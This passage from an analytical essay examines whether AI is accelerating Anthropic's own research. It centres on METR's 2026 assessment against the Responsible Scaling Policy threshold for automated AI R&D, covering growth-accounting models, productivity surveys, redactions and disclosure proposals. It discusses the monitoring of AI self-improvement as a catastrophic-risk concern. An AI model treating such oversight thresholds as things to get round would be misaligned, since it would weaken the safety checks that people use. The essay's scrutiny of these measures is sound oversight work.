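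Eth and Davidson put the return between 1 and 4. Davidson and Thomas Houlden later estimated 1.2 from computer vision, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models, but 0.96 for OpenAI after counting experimental compute. These estimates overlap too much to show that one field of AI has a higher return than another. Tadepalli's model doesn't apply to full automation, because it always leaves some tasks that only people can do.

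### Narrow acceleration and temporary spurts

Self-improvement requires AI to get better at AI research, but not at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise output in the wider economy. The condition for accelerating algorithmic efficiency depends only on narrow capabilities.

Broad capabilities might not accelerate even if efficiency does. Suppose efficiency doubles once in the first year, 1.5 times in the second and 2.25 times in the third, and each doubling adds 4 points to an index of broad capability in the first year, 2 in the second and 1 in the third. The index then rises by 4 points in the first year, 3 in the second and 2.25 in the third. This could happen if work outside AI research needed data that better algorithms couldn't replace.

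The boundary is probably not that sharp. Skill at improving algorithms probably comes with skill at mathematics and programming, because a computer can check answers in all three. A narrow system might also discover a method that lets models learn from far fewer examples, which would help in many other fields. Still, relying on one index is risky, because a model could become much better at running experiments without gaining many ECI points. Each point would then seem to add more to research effort than it really did.

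Even narrow progress could stall if AI improves only one component of training. Suppose training a model requires two processes, each using 50 units of compute, and AI makes the second process ten times as efficient. Total compute falls from 100 units to 55, so overall efficiency rises 1.82-fold. Another tenfold improvement in the second process reduces the total only to 50.5, which raises efficiency a further 1.09-fold. Overall efficiency can't quite double unless the first process improves too.

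Some components can also improve only up to a fixed limit. If the low-level code that runs calculations on the chips already achieves 50% of the maximum speed, perfect code can only double it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where testing an idea takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new architectures, which take more. They call the likely result a growth spurt. An analyst who measured the return to research during the spurt would get a high figure, but the return would fall afterward.

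METR has seen AI agents hit diminishing returns in the NanoGPT speedrun. Contributors' estimates imply that human labour costs about $2,500 per 1% improvement in speed. An agent found its first improvements cheaply, but its progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars. The agent's result comes from a single run on one task, and later models may do better. If other research tasks follow the same pattern, a 100-fold increase in AI labour would add much less to research effort than its share of spending suggests.

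## An attempt inside a laboratory

Anthropic's safety rules include a growth-accounting question. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, the company plans stricter security and monitoring for models that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. It will consider this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automated research.

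Acceleration counts as dramatic only if the pace of progress doubles and the doubling is plausibly due to AI. The new pace must be twice the fastest pace that capabilities sustained over at least three model generations before AI contributed significantly to research, and also twice the pace Anthropic would otherwise expect. It must also seem likely that progress would accelerate even more if the trend continued.

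In the policy's numerical example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows 9-fold. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, which is 81-fold growth. If compute still only triples, algorithmic efficiency has to grow 27-fold, which is three times its normal rate on a log scale. Some readers of an earlier version thought the threshold might refer to doubling researchers' productivity, and in April 2026 Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant progress in capabilities.

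METR's November 2026 assessment is the fullest public attempt to find out whether this has happened.

### What METR measured

Anthropic invited METR in as it prepared to sell shares to the public, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR accepted free tokens but no payment. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

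The main output measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR had scores for unreleased models, although it didn't ask to try the models themselves. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also knew when each model became available to most employees. That date is better than the release date for studying feedback, because a model can help with research long before it is released, or without ever being released.

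METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

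Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the rivals a poor guide to Anthropic's pace. The policy doesn't specify whether the "fastest rate" means the fastest at Anthropic or in the industry. If it means the industry, the more relevant figure may be 1.4, which is well short of a doubling.

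Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The conclusion drew partly on evidence that is not public.

### From a faster index to faster algorithms

METR's evidence fits into the growth-accounting framework as follows.

| Part of the account | What METR had | What it concluded publicly |
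|---|---|---|
| Growth of capability | AECI scores, including unreleased models | 1.9 times the earlier pace |
| Growth of training compute | Internal records | Faster growth did not cause the acceleration |
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | Estimates of algorithmic progress | Redacted |
| Research inputs | Headcount, AI use, surveys and interviews | AI probably causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80% |
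| Limits to further acceleration | Details of bottlenecks and forecasts | No clear bottleneck; details redacted |

The redactions cover the intermediate steps of the calculation. METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers.

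We can partly reconstruct the missing residual. Suppose training compute kept growing at its old rate, so that all the extra progress came from algorithms in the broad sense, including better data. Then

speed-up of algorithmic progress = 1 + (overall speed-up − 1) / (algorithms' share of earlier progress)

Estimates of that share run from about a third to three-quarters.

| Overall speed-up | Algorithms' share: one third | Half | Three-quarters |
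|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1×, METR's lowest alternative | 1.3× | 1.2× | 1.1× |
| 1.4×, with all developers | 2.2× | 1.8× | 1.5× |
| 1.9×, main estimate | 3.7× | 2.8× | 2.2× |
| 2.9×, METR's highest alternative | 6.7× | 4.8× | 3.5× |

If the main estimate is right, the pace of algorithmic progress has more than doubled, whichever share is correct. But the result depends more on the version of the index than on the share.

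The levels are harder to believe than the ratios. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) estimates from METR's chart that the recent trend is 29 AECI points a year, which implies about 15 a year before. With Cunningham and colleagues' slope of 6.5 points per unit of log compute, effective compute growth would have risen from about 10-fold to 87-fold a year, close to the policy's example. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that Anthropic's compute spending grows fourfold a year. If training compute grew at that rate in both periods, algorithmic efficiency growth would have risen from 2.6-fold to 22-fold a year.

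A 22-fold yearly gain from new methods alone would be extraordinary. The slope may be wrong for Anthropic's index, or some of the gain may come from purchased training data and longer reasoning. Compute spending also includes the cost of serving customers, so it may not track training compute closely.

Ruling out faster growth in training compute doesn't show that AI caused the speed-up. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI's help they now tried far more.

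METR subjectively estimates that AI deserves 80% of the credit for the acceleration in October 2026. It thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

Of the rise from 1 to 1.9, 80% is 0.72, so on this simple calculation AI would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, with other factors adding the rest. This could still satisfy the policy, which requires a doubling "substantially attributable" to automation, but it would not satisfy a rule that required AI alone to double the pace. Anthropic used something closer to that stricter test in April, when it described its acceleration as well short of a sustained doubling attributable to AI.

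### Why faster workers speed up progress by less

Evidence about individual workers suggests larger effects. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before coding agents. Kwa uses an economic model to estimate how much that raised a researcher's total output. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and AI helps with nothing else, then

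gain in a researcher's output = 8^0.5 = 2.83

This version of the model assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between coding and other work. Other values barely change the gain in total output. With an elasticity of 0.5, researchers would spend less of their time coding as it got faster, so they would have to code 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code. Their total output would rise 2.75-fold. With an elasticity of 2, they would spend more time coding, need only a 4.8-fold gain in speed, and raise their total output 2.91-fold.

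The value of the code matters more, because Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up routine code much more than important code. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In a randomised trial by METR in early 2025, ten open-source developers wrote an estimated 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Using a central value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold rise in code to 4.4-fold, and the gain in a researcher's output to about twofold. Kwa's overall estimate, which covers only coding agents, is about 2.5.

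Workers' own estimates are higher. The median in Anthropic's March survey was a fourfold gain. In informal Slack polls in October, where staff voted with emoji, the average was about 12-fold with the best internal model. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. In its earlier trial, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Those developers had less experience with AI than Anthropic's staff and used much weaker tools, but the trial shows that people can think AI is speeding them up when it is slowing them down.

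METR (2026) had already criticised how Anthropic used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but based this partly on other evidence. Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, asks Anthropic in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* to publish the survey question, say how long people spent answering, and define the gain precisely.

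Even an accurate fourfold gain for each worker would not quadruple research output, because research also needs compute for experiments. Kwa cites a rough formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed-up of research = (speed-up of labour)^0.55 × (increase in compute)^0.45

With compute unchanged, a fourfold speed-up of labour makes algorithmic research about 2.1 times as fast. Capability also depends on training compute, which better workers don't make grow faster. If training compute supplied half of earlier progress, the overall pace rises only to 0.5 × 2.1 + 0.5, or about 1.6 times the old one.

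| Estimate of a worker's gain | Worker's output | Speed of algorithmic research | Overall pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa, from code output | 2.5× | 1.7× | 1.3× |
| Anthropic's March survey | 4× | 2.1× | 1.6× |
| October Slack polls | 12× | 3.9× | 2.5× |

Here the formula covers only algorithmic research, whereas Kwa applies it to overall progress and concludes that a 3.5-fold gain per worker would reach Anthropic's threshold. In the policy's example, compute supplies half of progress, so algorithmic research has to go three times as fast, which requires a 7.4-fold gain per worker. Both calculations describe the initial effect, before faster discovery uses up the easier ideas.

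### What Anthropic reported in August

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered its models as of 15 July. The public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa reports that the private version, which METR read, was less definite, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

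METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Public readers could not tell how close the company's own estimate was to the threshold.

Later estimates based on AECI moved in the same direction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, compares METR's estimate of 1.9 with about 1.7 in Anthropic's documentation for a Haiku model and at least 1.5 in its documentation for Opus 5.5. He attributes the increase from 1.7 to 1.9 to the addition of recent internal models. These estimates use overlapping data, so they are more like successive updates of one measurement than independent confirmation.

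The August report also shows how a broad index can miss research ability. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes an internal system, Model 2, that scored only 1.5 AECI points above Mythos 5, less than a month's progress at the recent pace. But on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suggests Anthropic may have specialised it for internal work. If so, AECI would understate how much the model adds to research effort.

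### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, reads the assessment as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic was more cautious, stating in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

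Cotra also estimates the gain in labour needed to double progress. She estimates that algorithmic progress would have to be two to three times as fast. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, the gain in labour is the square of that, or four to nine times. Discoveries would also have become harder after months of faster progress, so she raises her estimate to perhaps 10-fold, which she notes is surprisingly close to the 12-fold gain in the Slack polls.

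The match is weaker evidence than it looks because the required gain depends on the assumptions. If algorithmic progress is three times as fast, the required gain is 7-fold when labour has a weight of 0.55 and 16-fold when it has a weight of 0.4. Cotra's calculation also assumes that doubling research effort doubles the rate of discovery. If doubling effort raised the rate by only 62% (a λ of 0.7 in Jones's law), the required gain with equal weights would be 23-fold, and a 12-fold gain would be too small to explain the doubling, even before allowing for exaggeration in the polls.

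One objection to the 1.9 figure is that Mythos belongs to a larger class of model than the earlier Opus models. A jump in size could raise the average pace for a year without changing the long-run trend. Suppose AECI had been rising by 15 points a year and a larger model added 14 points once. The index would rise by 29 points that year, as if the trend had nearly doubled, but by only 15 the next year.

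Mowshowitz accepts that one could defend this explanation from the public models alone. The later internal models make it much less plausible, because they continued to improve faster than the old trend. But dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, still fits the data quite well. On that reading, there is a lasting acceleration, but the pace has not doubled. METR's finding on training compute makes it less likely that size explains the whole speed-up, though compute that grows steadily over several years can still arrive in large steps.

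The comparison period is another weak point, because Anthropic's progress was relatively slow before late 2025, which makes the later pace look more impressive. Across the industry, however, Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in the best ECI score to April 2024, almost exactly when METR's comparison period begins. The industry was already moving faster during that period, even if Anthropic wasn't getting the full benefit. Measuring Anthropic against its own slower period could count catching up with rivals as acceleration.

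A faster rise on benchmarks also does not establish an equal improvement in ordinary research. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks and notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. Ramez Naam compared benchmark-based forecasts with OpenAI's internal work and found that task horizons there grew much more slowly than predicted, which is a reason to take that limit seriously. METR found that AI at Anthropic could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs that this could change soon.

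These objections mainly concern whether the pace has doubled. The policy's requirement about the cause is easier to meet, since AI's role need only be plausible and substantial. The policy also covers expected as well as observed progress, so Anthropic need not wait until a doubling is certain. Cotra's conclusion is therefore a reasonable application of the policy, although the published evidence also fits a lasting acceleration of less than twofold.

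Crossing the threshold would not show that the feedback will sustain itself. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the loop into the effects of capability on labour, labour on research effort, and research effort on capability. He now thinks the first effect is much stronger than he had believed. He also infers that additional labour has produced a roughly twofold speed-up despite a shortage of compute. This counts against the strictest views of compute bottlenecks, though a bottleneck could still appear later. The inference depends on METR's judgement that AI caused most of the acceleration.

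Davidson attributes some of the faster progress to reinforcement learning, which made each unit of research effort more productive. Crediting all the extra progress to AI labour would therefore overestimate the feedback from AI. The more of the speed-up we attribute to an unusually productive method, the higher we should estimate the return to research for that period. Whether the return stays high depends on what researchers find next. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, highlights METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders cannot check the supporting analysis because of the redactions.

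### The figures laboratories would need to publish

Cunningham and colleagues request data from laboratories, and Chan and colleagues propose a breakdown of compute in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. Together, the data and the breakdown would fill many of the gaps in METR's public account. In the dispute over Anthropic, these and related figures would each help with a different part of the calculation.

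| Figure | What it would help establish |
|---|---|
| Training compute for each major model, including reinforcement learning | Whether Mythos was a jump in size or in method |
| Results from old and new methods at the same compute and at several scales | How much algorithmic efficiency improved |
| Spending on training data, and tests of old methods on new data | How much of the residual came from better data |
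| Researchers and engineers by seniority, with total research spending and input prices | How much faster human research effort grew |
| Compute for experiments and for AI research labour, reported separately | Whether AI labour or extra experiments drove discovery |
| Capability scores with internal availability dates | When each model could begin to affect research |

Data on workers' gains should include the survey wording, the number of people asked and the full range of answers. Kwa's model also requires the share of time researchers spend coding, because code output could rise by the same amount if they coded faster or for longer. Having people grade samples of old and new code for usefulness, without knowing which is which, would help correct for programs becoming longer and less valuable.

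Some of these figures are commercially sensitive. A laboratory could publish growth rates without the levels of spending or compute, and wait to publish details of particular methods. An outside evaluator could check the underlying records and publish how much faster algorithmic efficiency had grown, without describing any algorithm. Even growth rates might help a competitor judge which investments were producing results, so laboratories may be unwilling to publish them unless their rivals do too.

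Evaluators also need access that a company can't withdraw when a question becomes inconvenient. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. Anthropic could also decline individual data requests and decide alone what to redact. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.
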